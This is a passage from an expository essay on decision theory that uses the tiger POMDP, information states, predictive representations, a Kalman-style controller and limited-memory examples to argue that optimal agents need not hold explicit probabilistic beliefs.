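In the last row, an updater that assumes 85% applies Bayes' rule without a slip. At a lead of two it is 97% sure and opens a door, but it meets the tiger 31% of the time instead of 3%. By its own reckoning its prospects are worth 19.4. They are really worth −108.6, while a machine that listens forever and ignores what it hears gets −20. (The best policy at 60% waits for a lead of eight growls, and even that does only slightly better than never opening a door.)

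So an agent can be optimal even when its beliefs are incorrect, and updating its beliefs perfectly does not guarantee that it will be close to optimal. Biehl and Virgo point out that consistency depends only on the machine, not its environment. Moving the updater from one house to another changes its value by more than a hundred points but does not change its consistency.

The updater cannot detect its mistake from the growls, because it treats the accuracy as fixed at 85% and considers only hypotheses about where the tiger is. Two growls about the same tiger agree 74.5% of the time when the accuracy is 85%, but only 52% of the time when it is 60%, so a few dozen pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the two accuracies. To use this evidence, the updater would also need a distribution over accuracies.

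### Who supplies the probabilities?

All these values depend on the environment's true probabilities. In a textbook problem the modeller specifies them, but in most applications nobody knows them. If nobody knows the hearing accuracy, what makes a policy optimal?

A policy can be optimal even if nobody knows that it is. If the accuracy is in fact 85%, the counter is optimal, just as a bridge can be strong enough although nobody has calculated the load. But a designer who has to choose a policy without knowing the environment still needs some way to rank policies.

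The usual way is to put a prior distribution over the possible environments and average. If environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$, the value of a policy becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_E p(E)\, J_E(\pi).$$

Russell and Subramanian use this formula, and in their account the distribution belongs to the designer.

Suppose the accuracy is either 85% or 60%, each with probability one half, and never changes. The counter that waits for a lead of two averages −44.6, while always listening gives −20. Among machines that wait for some fixed lead, the best waits for five, which is worth 2.9 at 85% accuracy and −21.4 at 60%, for an average of −9.3.

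An agent that learns how accurate its hearing is can do better, and we can calculate how it should behave by treating that accuracy as part of the hidden state. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) uses this method for a controller that sees the state of a system but does not know its transition probabilities. The state $x$ becomes a pair $(x, \theta)$, where the unknown parameters $\theta$ never change. A single POMDP then covers both learning about the environment and acting in it.

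The enlarged tiger problem has four hidden states, one for each combination of side and accuracy. The lead no longer summarises the history. "Left, left" and "left, right, left, right, left, left" both give the left a lead of two, but the tiger is on the left with probability 0.86 after the first sequence and 0.77 after the second, because the contradictions make the lower accuracy more likely. No policy can average more than 0.8, which is what an agent would get if it were told the accuracy at the start. The optimal policy's value therefore lies between −9.3 and 0.8.

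The argument from behaviour applies unchanged to this enlarged problem. The optimal policy must respond to contradictions between growls, and any machine that responds correctly is optimal, including a lookup table.

A designer who does not want to commit to a prior can rank policies by their worst case, choosing the one that maximises $\min_E J_E(\pi)$. If the possible accuracies are 85% and 60%, this policy waits for a lead of eight. Its value is −6.6 at 85% and −17.8 at 60%, and no policy can guarantee more than −17.8 because none does better at 60%. If an accuracy of 50% is also possible, the sounds may carry no information. *Convex Is Back* works out this special case, in which the best an agent can do is listen forever. When 50% is included among the possible accuracies, always listening is the only policy that guarantees −20.

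The worst-case rule and the average select different policies, but both depend only on the value of each policy in each environment. A designer who chose a policy of waiting for a lead of eight need not have thought 60% accuracy more likely than 85%, though an observer might explain the agent's caution by saying that it believes its accuracy is 60%.

A third possible source of the probabilities is the agent itself. According to Russell and Subramanian, the classical idea of perfect rationality takes the expectation "according to the agent's own beliefs". By this standard, the updater that assumes 85% is perfectly rational in the house where the truth is 60%, since it does what is best by its own estimate. The counter has no explicit beliefs, so it cannot be scored unless someone first attributes beliefs to it. Machines with the same policy can therefore have different values, so the first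 premise fails.

People who think rationality means making sensible use of one's information have good reason to prefer the subjective standard, because it doesn't penalise an agent for evidence it never had. But the standard already assumes that the agent has beliefs, so it cannot show that good performance requires them. It also leaves out a difference that a designer needs to know about, since one agent that is perfectly rational by this standard gets 19.4 and another gets −108.6.

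### Learning the policy without a model

Explicit beliefs about the environment can help an agent learn. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) tests posterior sampling on a shorter tiger game, which has an unknown parameter and ends when a door opens. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the parameter, draws a value from it, follows a policy that is optimal for that value, and updates the distribution with what it observes. In all three versions of the game, total regret grew more slowly than the number of games played, so the average shortfall per game shrank. In one run that the paper follows in detail, the policy became optimal or nearly so.

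But an agent can also learn without a model. Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour in response to rewards without estimating the transition and observation probabilities. Sinha and Mahajan note that a belief state depends on those probabilities, so model-free agents cannot use one. These agents keep some other agent state, such as a window of the most recent observations and actions.

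In the tiger problem, a very simple learner could try three counters, which open a door at a lead of one, two or three. It runs each one ten thousand times and averages the discounted rewards. The averages will be near −73.6, 19.4 and 16.3, with chance errors much smaller than the gaps between them, so the learner keeps the counter that opens a door at a lead of two. This is the optimal policy, and the learner has found it without estimating how accurate its hearing is or how likely the tiger is to be on either side.

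The learner does store three averages, which estimate how well each counter performs and stay the same whichever side the current tiger is on. Sinha and Mahajan mention earlier work that separates an agent's summary of its current situation from its summary of what it knows about the environment. The tally of growls is the first kind of summary and the averages are the second, but neither is a posterior distribution.

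This learner had a head start because somebody supplied the tally, so trial and error only had to find the right threshold. If the learner had remembered only the last two sounds, it could not have told "left, right, right", a lead of one for the right, from a true lead of two. Even without a model, what a learner can achieve depends on what it remembers.

### Have the beliefs only moved to the designer?

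Even if a lookup table contains no beliefs, one could object that it still depends on probabilities, because its designer did the Bayesian reasoning in advance and stored the conclusions in the table. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, extracted their graph for the tiger problem from a solution computed over belief states.

This is often how it happens, but the designer may have worked out only that if the machine has heard two more growls from the left than from the right, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970. This conditional statement is equally true in every run. When the machine is running and has just heard its second growl, the designer may be asleep, with no idea what it has heard, in which case nobody has a belief state at that moment.

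The designer doesn't need to have worked out the conditional either. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) search directly for the best policy graph with a limited number of nodes, without referring to the value of the optimal Bayesian solution. Their algorithms handle large problems well but slow down quickly as the graph grows, so they suit large problems where a fairly simple policy is nearly optimal. If a designer filled in the table by rolling dice and happened to get every entry right, the table would earn as much reward as a calculated one.

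She would not get every entry right, because there are $3^{1{,}048{,}575}$ ways to fill in a table for the first twenty steps. The objection is right that anyone who came across a machine that played the tiger problem optimally could safely conclude that something in its past had depended on how accurate its hearing was, whether a calculation, a long period of trial and error, or a contest that eliminated worse machines. But that conclusion is about how the machine became optimal, and of those three origins only the calculation might have involved a posterior.

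### Is a lookup table an agent?

Some readers will feel that a table doesn't decide anything, so it can't be an optimal *agent*. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. It would pass for intelligent. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because any intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers who chose the conversations. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

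Block concludes that two systems can behave alike and differ in intelligence. This is compatible with the argument from behaviour, on which two systems that behave alike have the same value. Someone who accepts both will say that the table earns 19.4 and is not intelligent.

The objection is stronger against the further claim that optimal agents can do without beliefs. If a table is not an agent, it cannot be a counterexample to the view that every optimal agent has beliefs. But the counter can be the counterexample instead. It has five internal states and a rule for moving between them, and it responds to each growl as it comes, without a vast store of prepared answers. Someone could deny that the counter is an agent because it has no explicit beliefs, but that would make "every optimal agent has explicit beliefs" true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what good performance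 requires.

Definitions in the literature are broader. Russell and Subramanian count any physical entity as an agent if we wish to view it in terms of its perceptions and actions. They deliberately add no further conditions, partly to accommodate researchers who hold that a system can do the right thing without reasoning or planning. Biehl and Virgo also require an agent to have beliefs and goals under some consistent interpretation, but the lookup table meets their conditions. Like the tape recorder, it encodes the correct posterior, and its actions are optimal given that posterior. The table keeps far more detail than it needs, which their definition permits because many internal states can share one belief.

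### Histories that never occur, and goals that change

An optimal policy can prescribe anything after histories that it never produces. Suppose the counter has a twin that acts exactly like it, except that if a door opens at step 1, the twin then opens the left door forever, which is worth −900. Both machines are optimal, but many people would call the twin defective, and might take this to suggest that value doesn't capture everything about rationality.

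The defect is in the twin's behaviour, so it gives no reason to look inside the machine. It also lowers the twin's value as soon as a history that exposes it has any chance of occurring. If the agent's hand has one chance in a thousand of slipping at step 1 and opening a door, the twin's value is lower than the counter's by $0.001 \times 0.95 \times (19.4 + 900)$, or about 0.87, and the twin is no longer optimal. When such a history is impossible, leaving it out can be good engineering. Kaelbling and colleagues remove the nodes of their tiger graph that an agent starting from complete uncertainty will never visit. The smaller graph works just as well for that agent, but might not for one that started with a hint about where the tiger was.

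Explicit beliefs have a practical advantage when the goal changes. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door falls from 100 to 10, the agent should open a door after a single growl, which is worth 57.9. The old counter still waits for a lead of two and gets 33.3. A Bayesian updater that works out its cut-off from the rewards could adjust at once, while the counter and the table would need more training or a designer to change them. This is a good reason to build agents with explicit beliefs.

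It does not refute the argument from behaviour, because an agent that has to cope with different penalties faces a different decision problem. We can describe that problem as a larger POMDP in which the penalty is part of the state and the agent observes it at the start. A counter with two thresholds, one for each penalty, solves this problem as well as an updater does, and a large enough table would too. Machines with the same policy still have the same value, although the policy must now specify what to do under each penalty.

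*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) likewise states that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. With a single penalty of 100, the agent in the tiger problem never has to distinguish a lead of two from a lead of three, because it opens a door before the lead reaches three. Higher penalties would make it wait for leads of three, four or more. A counter would need more internal states to handle all these cases, each matching another possible value of the posterior.

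## Summaries of history that are not beliefs and lose nothing

The proof that an agent can act optimally on its belief state required only that the belief determine the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next belief. It did not require the belief to be a distribution over hidden states, so an agent can also act optimally on any other summary of the history that has these two properties.

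### The two conditions

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that compresses each history $h$ into a summary $z = \sigma(h)$. The summary is an information state if, for every history and every action $a$, it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \sigma(h),a] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z' \mid h,a) = P(z' \mid \sigma(h),a).$$

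Someone who knows the summary can therefore predict the next reward, and the next value of the summary, as well as someone who knows the whole history. The best values then satisfy a Bellman equation over summaries:

$$V(z) = \max_a \Big[\,r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a)\,V(z')\Big]$$

Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent that takes a maximising action at each $z$ is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. For a finite problem, the proof is the same backward induction as before, with $z$ in place of the belief. For an endless discounted problem, they also assume that rewards are bounded and that $r(z,a)$ and $P(z' \mid z,a)$ are the same at every step.

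The belief state meets both conditions, and the complete history trivially does too. In the tiger problem, a tally of growls that can grow without limit also meets them. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a window of the last few observations generally does not. An agent that relies on such a window may lose reward.

Some information states are much easier to maintain than a belief. Subramanian and colleagues include the example of a factory machine whose wear the operator cannot see while it runs. The operator can run it, or pay to stop and inspect it and then repair or replace it. The operator needs to remember only the machine's condition when last inspected, repaired or replaced, and how long ago that was. To update this pair, the operator adds one to the elapsed time, or resets it and records the new condition.

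If the machine has a 10% chance of breaking down in each period, the pair "new, five periods ago" corresponds to a 59% probability that it still works. If the chance is 20%, the same pair corresponds to 33%. An operator who doesn't know the chance of a breakdown can still keep track of the pair, though not the belief state, and learn by trial and error when to inspect.

### Leaving out what does not matter

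Anyone who knows the breakdown rate can still compute the belief from the pair of numbers in the factory example. With other information states, part of the belief cannot be recovered.

Suppose each tiger is either old or young, with equal probability, and its age has no effect on the rewards. Old tigers growl at a low pitch 80% of the time, and young ones growl at a high pitch 80% of the time. There are now four hidden states, one for each combination of side and age. After two low growls from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970 and old with probability 0.941. After one low and one high growl from the left, it is still on the left with probability 0.970, but the probability that it is old is 0.5.

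The tally is 2 in both cases, so no map from tallies to probabilities can give the correct belief state. The tally is still an information state, because the rewards and the next tally depend on the tiger's side, not its age. An agent that ignores pitch plays optimally, though it cannot tell how old the tiger is or predict the pitch of the next growl.

Subramanian and colleagues make the same point with a process that has two components, only one of which affects the reward. That component is an information state by itself, although it cannot predict the next observation. They contrast their definition with a stricter one from earlier work, which also required the summary to predict the hidden state, so that every information state encoded the belief by definition.

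### Predictions instead of hidden states

An agent can also do without hidden states altogether and store predictions about what it will observe. In the original tiger problem, let $q$ be the probability that the next growl comes from the left if the agent listens. Whichever door hides the tiger, the chance of hearing a growl from the left and then one from the right is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. The chance of hearing two from the left is therefore $q - 0.1275$. Dividing by $q$ gives the new prediction after a growl from the left, and similar reasoning gives the one after a growl from the right:

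$$q \;\to\; 1 - \frac{0.1275}{q} \quad\text{(left)}, \qquad\qquad q \;\to\; \frac{0.1275}{1-q} \quad\text{(right)}.$$

Starting from 0.5, one growl from the left raises $q$ to 0.745 and a second raises it to 0.829. A machine that opens the right door when $q$ exceeds 0.8, opens the left door when $q$ falls below 0.2, and resets $q$ to 0.5 afterwards follows the optimal policy. The probability it computes with, $q$, is about the next sound rather than the tiger's location.

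*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) develops this idea in general. A test is a sequence of actions paired with observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions that is enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

Their main example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if the move would take it off the end. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 only if it resets when the system is already there, and otherwise observes 0. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, to 0.375 after three or four, and eventually towards 0.2.

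No fixed-length window of past observations can model this system exactly, because the last reset may have happened before the window begins. An agent can model it exactly with a belief over the five positions, or with two predictions: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. It needs both predictions because the first is 0.5 after either one float or two, while the second is 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two.

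Updating those two numbers requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues concentrate on linear representations, in which the prediction for any test is a weighted sum of the stored ones, and here a linear representation needs five tests. The weights can be negative. If $p_k$ is the chance of a 1 from resetting after $k$ floats, for example, then

$$p_{k+4} = 0.0625 + 0.75\,p_{k+2} - 0.0625\,p_k,$$

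and this rule predicts future observations without referring to the five positions.

A linear representation never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has hidden states. Each test $t$ has a list $u(t)$ of the probabilities of passing it from each hidden state. The prediction for $t$ after history $h$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,u_s(t)$, where $b$ is the belief after $h$. An algorithm adds tests as long as it can find one whose list is not a linear combination of the lists it already has. With $n$ hidden states, each list has $n$ entries, so the algorithm can add at most $n$ tests.

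Their definition leaves out rewards because they were interested in prediction, not control. This can matter if, for example, a switch doubles all future rewards but has no effect on anything the agent observes. The agent has to remember whether it has flipped the switch, but every prediction about observations is the same either way. Predictions are enough for control if they also determine the expected reward, as $q$ does in the tiger problem.

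### A controller with no probabilities

Engineers have long used another kind of summary for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Let $x$ be a boat's distance from the middle of a channel. At each step the boat moves by the push $u$ that the controller applies, plus a random drift $w$. The controller then gets a reading $y$ of the boat's position with a random error $v$:

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad y = x + v.$$

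The drift and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the controller should minimise the average cost per step in the long run. (A discount factor would change the coefficients below but not the form of the answer.)

The textbook solution estimates the boat's position first. Let $s$ be the variance of the position just before a reading arrives. The best estimate gives the reading a weight of $s/(s+1)$, which leaves a variance of $s/(s+1)$, and the next drift adds 1. Once the process settles down, $s = s/(s+1) + 1$, or $s^2 = s+1$. Hence $s = 1.618$, the weight on the reading is 0.618, and the new estimate is

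$$m' = 0.382\,(m+u) + 0.618\,y'.$$

To choose the push, suppose that being at $x$ adds $p x^2$ to the total cost from now on. The best push, $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x$, minimises $u^2 + p(x+u)^2$, and the minimum is $\frac{p}{1+p}\,x^2$. Adding the immediate cost $x^2$ gives $p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}$, which again has the solution 1.618. The controller can't see $x$, so it uses its estimate $m$ instead and pushes by $u = -0.618\,m$.

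The estimate is now unnecessary. Since $m = -1.618\,u$, the sum $m+u$ equals $-0.618\,u$, and substituting this into the formula for $m'$ gives

$$u' = -0.618\,\big(0.382 \times (-0.618\,u) + 0.618\,y'\big) = 0.146\,u - 0.382\,y'.$$

An optimal controller can therefore store its last push and compute the next one as 0.146 times the last push minus 0.382 times the new reading. It stores no probability or variance. Its average cost per step is 2.236, the lowest possible for any controller with the same readings. The average cost is 2.261 for the best rule that uses only the latest reading, $u = -0.41\,y$, and 1.618 for a controller given the boat's exact position.

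The controller can ignore the variance because nothing it does can change it. If the position has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected value of $x^2$ is $m^2 + \sigma^2$, so uncertainty adds $\sigma^2$ whichever push the controller chooses. In the tiger problem, the agent can reduce its uncertainty by listening, so it has to keep track of how uncertain it is.

An observer who knows the noise levels can still work out the full posterior from the last push. It is normal with mean $-1.618\,u$ and variance 0.618. The same controller is also optimal if the drift and the error both have a variance of 100, because the weight on the reading depends only on the ratio of the two variances, but the posterior variance is then 61.8. The controller doesn't contain the posterior variance, so the observer has to get it from the environment.

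### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller, such as the tiger counter, is a machine with finitely many internal states. Hansen's *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (1998) gave an algorithm that improves such a controller directly.

The algorithm first calculates the controller's value for each combination of internal state and hidden state by solving a system of linear equations. It then applies the Bellman equation once over belief states, which produces candidate internal states. It adds these candidates to the controller, or uses them to replace existing states that are worse whatever the hidden state. It also deletes states that the controller no longer needs. Each round makes the controller at least as good from every starting belief, and better from some, unless it is already optimal. Hansen also proves that the algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the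 optimum after finitely many rounds.

Hansen's algorithm may never reach the optimum, because some POMDPs have no optimal finite controller. His nine test problems averaged about nine hidden states, and five of them had small optimal controllers. For the other four, the algorithm built controllers with roughly two hundred to several hundred internal states without converging to an optimal one. Hansen concludes that the difficulty of a POMDP depends mainly on how large a controller must be to perform well, and not just on the number of states, actions and observations.

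The designer uses beliefs during planning and again at the start, to pick the initial internal state with the highest value for the starting belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) includes this choice in its definition of a controller, as a function from the initial belief to the initial memory state. After that, the controller needs only its update and output rules.

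### The least memory a policy needs

Meuleau and colleagues note that any policy can be represented by a machine of this kind, if it may have infinitely many internal states. For a given policy $\pi$, we can say exactly how many are necessary. Call two histories $h$ and $h'$ equivalent if the policy treats every continuation of them alike:

$$\pi(a \mid h c) = \pi(a \mid h' c) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every continuation } c.$$

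A continuation is any further sequence of actions and observations, including the empty sequence. The smallest machine with a fixed update rule has one internal state for each class of equivalent histories.

It cannot have fewer. If a machine is in the same internal state after $h$ and after $h'$, it will respond identically to whatever follows, so the two histories must be equivalent. It doesn't need more either, because the classes can serve as the internal states. Equivalent histories call for the same action now, and they remain equivalent after the same further action and observation, so both the output rule and the update rule are well defined. (Subramanian and colleagues trace the traditional notion of state, a summary sufficient for mapping inputs to outputs, to Nerode in 1958.)

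The optimal tiger policy sorts the histories it can produce into five classes. The agent listens at a lead of zero or one, but these leads belong to different classes because the next growl can lead to different actions. At a lead of one, another growl from the leading side makes the agent open a door, while at a lead of zero it listens again after a growl from either side. The belief state also takes five values on these histories, so here it keeps exactly the distinctions the policy requires.

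When the tigers differ in age, the belief can take infinitely many values. The agent may hear any number of growls before one side leads by two, and the pitch of each growl is evidence about the tiger's age. The policy still needs only five internal states.

An optimal policy may need even less than an information state. Suppose the agent is told at the start of each round whether the treasure is worth 10 or 11. Waiting for a lead of two growls is best in both cases, so the five-state counter can ignore the announcement and still be optimal. But when the counter reaches 2, opening the door brings an average of 6.68 if the treasure is worth 10 and 7.65 if it is worth 11. The counter's state therefore does not determine the expected reward, and the counter fails the first condition. The two conditions guarantee that acting on a summary loses nothing, but an optimal machine need not meet them.

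An optimal policy that breaks ties according to the time can choose different actions after histories that lead to the same belief, so the machine that implements it also needs a clock. A policy that depends only on the belief never needs more internal states than there are beliefs, because equal beliefs remain equal after the same action and observation.

The same reasoning explains how a small POMDP can lack an optimal finite controller. Suppose half of the growls are loud and come from the tiger's side 85% of the time, while the other half are faint and come from the tiger's side 60% of the time. A loud growl multiplies the odds by 17/3, and a faint one multiplies them by 3/2. No power of 17/3 equals a power of 3/2, so loud growls on one side never exactly cancel faint growls on the other, and the odds can take infinitely many values before the agent opens a door. For any two of these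 values, some run of further growls makes opening a door optimal from one but not from the other. An optimal controller must distinguish all of these values, so it needs infinitely many internal states. A finite controller can still come as close to the optimum as we like.

### Summaries that are nearly good enough

Subramanian and colleagues also allow the two conditions to hold approximately. Suppose an agent estimates expected rewards from its summary with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. It also estimates the probabilities of the next summary, with errors that add up to at most $\delta$ over all possible next values. If the agent treats its estimates as exact and plans optimally, it falls short of the best attainable value by at most $2\alpha$, where

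$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $\rho$ converts errors in probability into errors in value. When $\delta$ is measured this way, $\rho$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent assigns to its summaries.

We can apply the bound to an agent that keeps the unlimited tally and assumes its hearing is 85% accurate when it is actually 86% accurate. Its largest reward error is at a lead of one, where it expects −6.5 from opening a door but the true expected reward is −5.4, so $\varepsilon = 1.1$. Its probabilities for the next tally are off by at most $\delta = 0.028$, and $\rho$ is about 4.5. The bound allows a loss of up to 49, but the agent loses nothing, because waiting for a lead of two is optimal at both accuracies. The formula counts the worst error at every step, but this agent would incur it only by opening a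 door at a lead of one, which it never does.

The bound is more useful as a guide to learning, because the agent can estimate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from its own experience without a list of hidden states. Subramanian and colleagues use this to train summaries, adjusting the compression rule and the two sets of estimates together to reduce the errors. They note that earlier methods based on finite memory or recurrent networks often performed well but had no such guarantee. Their bound is also tighter by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than an earlier one for agents that store approximate beliefs. This factor is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

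A similar result holds for a designer who cares about the worst case instead of the average. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) defines approximate information states without probabilities and proves that the loss from planning with them is bounded.

### Catching a ball

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people catch fly balls. In one theory, the catcher predicts where the ball will land and runs there. In the other, the catcher follows a simple visual rule, such as keeping the angle of gaze to the ball constant while running. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) modelled the task as a POMDP to see whether such rules would emerge from optimal control.

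Their simulated catcher chooses how hard to run in each direction and how to turn its gaze. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and it sees the ball less accurately when the ball is far away or off to the side of its gaze. At each step it plans ahead to minimise a combination of its final distance from the ball, uncertainty about the ball and itself, and effort. It then makes the first move of that plan and plans again.

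Belousov and colleagues began with a setting from an earlier experiment with people, in which a ball flies 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher starts about 6 metres from where it will land. The simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball and followed all four rules in the literature about as precisely as people had. For example, the tangent of the angle of elevation rose at a steady rate, and the bearing of the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The same happened when they doubled all the distances.

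When the landing point was moved too far away to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked round again when the ball was close. All four rules failed, even during the final approach, when the catcher was watching the ball. In further simulations that varied the noise and reaction time, the catcher relied on prediction when reactions were slow and predictions reliable, and looked back at the ball repeatedly when predictions were poor.

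The planner that produced these runs represented its beliefs explicitly throughout, as a mean and a covariance matrix that it updated with an extended Kalman filter. Yet an observer who saw only the first set of catches could have explained them with a gaze rule and no beliefs. This fits the argument that value depends on behaviour, but it doesn't quite establish the claim in the paper's title. The simulations showed that near-optimal runs follow the rules, but did not compare the planner's performance with that of a catcher controlled by the rules. The planner itself is also only approximately optimal, because it plans only a limited time ahead and assumes that future observations will take their most likely values.

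Belousov and colleagues conclude that only an internal model can explain the catches in which the catcher looks away. Two balls that require different sprints must leave the catcher in different internal states when it turns its back, or it would run to the same place for both. But the catcher could remember just a direction and a time to look up, without storing a probability distribution over the ball's path.

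### Are these beliefs in another notation?

A defender of beliefs could reply that most of these summaries encode the belief state. In the tiger problem, $q = 0.15 + 0.7b$, where $b$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, so either number determines the other. Multiplying the boat controller's last push by −1.618 gives the posterior mean. On this view, an optimal agent still has beliefs, though it may write them in an unusual notation.

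The reply about encoded beliefs is correct for these two machines but not in general. The tally that ignores a tiger's age is an information state, yet nobody can recover the posterior from it. Predictions can also lose part of the posterior. If two hidden states give every test the same probability, no list of predictions can distinguish them. They have separate probabilities only because the modeller chose to list two states instead of one.

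Even the weaker claim that an optimal agent must encode the probabilities of whatever affects its rewards is false. The counter that ignores the announcement about the treasure is optimal, although its internal state leaves out a fact that changes its expected reward. It has to keep only the information that makes a difference to its choices. In this game that includes the lead in growls, from which an observer can calculate the probability that the tiger is on the left. How much an optimal agent has to encode therefore depends on the decisions it has to make in the problem.

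The reply is also weaker for explicit beliefs. The machine that stores $q$ has an explicit probability, although it is about sounds, so it is consistent with the view that optimal agents must reason with probabilities of some kind. The boat controller is a counterexample to that view, because it only multiplies its last push and its latest reading by two fixed numbers and adds the results.

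## Optimal behaviour when memory is limited

An agent whose memory is an information state can do as well as one that remembers everything. If its memory holds less than an information state, the agent lacks perfect recall. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three conditions: the agent never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart.

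Without perfect recall, the best policy may have to change over time or involve randomness, and it is no longer obvious what the agent should believe.

### A clock or a coin in place of memory

Sinha and Mahajan give an example with a row of numbered cells. In each cell, the agent chooses between two actions. The right one gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, and the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. Each cell has one of two colours. The agent sees only the colour of its current cell and remembers nothing. The right action follows a pattern that never repeats, because the cells that need the rarer action (among them the 4th, 7th, 11th and 16th) lie further and further apart.

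An agent with a clock can ignore the colours. If it has made no mistakes, it is in cell $t$ at step $t$, so it can read the right action off a list. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that has to use the same deterministic rule at every step can only assign one action to each colour. The best such rule gets two cells right and the next one wrong, over and over, which is worth

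$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3} \approx 4.0.$$

Sinha and Mahajan estimate by simulation that randomising hardly helps in this example. It does help in their other example, where the agent has no observations and no memory, so a fixed deterministic rule must repeat one action forever. The first action always gives a reward of −0.5, and the second gives −1, 0 or 2 depending on which of three hidden states the world is in. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed rule takes the first action with probability about 0.39 and the second the rest of the time.

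The tiger problem shows both effects. A machine with fixed deterministic rules and only three internal states, *ready*, *left* and *right*, can do no better than always listening, which is worth −20. When it opens a door, it is right at most 85% of the time, and it would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than listening.

Suppose the machine can also act at random. In *left* it opens the right door with probability $q$ and otherwise listens again, staying in *left* if the growl comes from the left and returning to *ready* if it comes from the right. In *right* it does the reverse. If $q = 1$, this is the machine worth −73.6. The best $q$ is about 0.21, which is worth −9.3. Because the machine usually listens several times in *left* before opening a door, it can hear a growl from the right and return to *ready* before it opens the wrong one.

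A clock helps much more. The machine can work in cycles of three steps. It listens and records the side, then listens again and returns to *ready* if the two growls disagree. At the third step, it opens the opposite door if it is still in *left* or *right*, and otherwise listens. It then starts a new cycle in *ready*, whatever it has heard. The two growls agree with probability 0.745, so

$$V = -1 - 0.95 + 0.95^2\,(0.745 \times 6.68 - 0.255) + 0.95^3\,V, \qquad V \approx 16.2.$$

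This is close to the optimum of 19.4, but the clock is also a form of memory. If we build the clock into the machine, it needs six internal states, one for each combination of step and label that can occur. The counter needs only five and earns more. Whether a time-varying policy counts as using little memory therefore depends on whether the agent has to keep track of the time itself.

Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar effect in agents that can process only a limited amount of information per step. In some problems, the best policy is periodic, and an algorithm that searches for the best unchanging policy will not converge.

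### The designer's belief

An agent with too little memory cannot solve the Bellman equation over its own internal states. The best action in the state *left* depends on how the agent got there, which depends on its policy at earlier steps. Sinha and Mahajan describe this as a problem of decentralised control, even though there is only one agent. At each step the agent resembles a different member of a team whose members share a goal but not all of their information.

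The designer of the team can still plan step by step. In what Sinha and Mahajan call the designer's approach, the designer chooses a decision rule $\pi_t$ for each step, which says what the agent will do in each internal state. The designer's distribution over world states and memory states, $\xi_t(s,m)$, then follows from the previous one and the chosen rule, $\xi_{t+1} = \phi(\xi_t, \pi_t)$. The best value satisfies a Bellman equation over these distributions:

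$$V(\xi) = \max_{\pi}\big[\,r(\xi,\pi) + \gamma\, V(\phi(\xi,\pi))\,\big]$$

In the three-step cycle for the tiger problem, just before the third step, $\xi$ assigns probability 0.361 to "tiger left, label *left*", 0.011 to "tiger left, label *right*" and 0.128 to "tiger left, label *ready*", with matching figures for a tiger on the right. The designer can calculate these probabilities before the game starts and then give the agent a list of rules. To follow them, the agent needs its label and the time, but not the probabilities.

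The expression in brackets is a convex function of the decision rule, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible rules, where the rule chooses each action with certainty. An agent whose rule can change with time therefore never needs to randomise. Sinha and Mahajan believe this result is new for agents with limited memory.

The argument fails if the agent must use the same rule at every step, because the designer cannot choose the best corner separately for each step. A random rule may then do better than any deterministic one.

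### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example of a problem in which randomising helps. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

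He has to treat the two junctions alike. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

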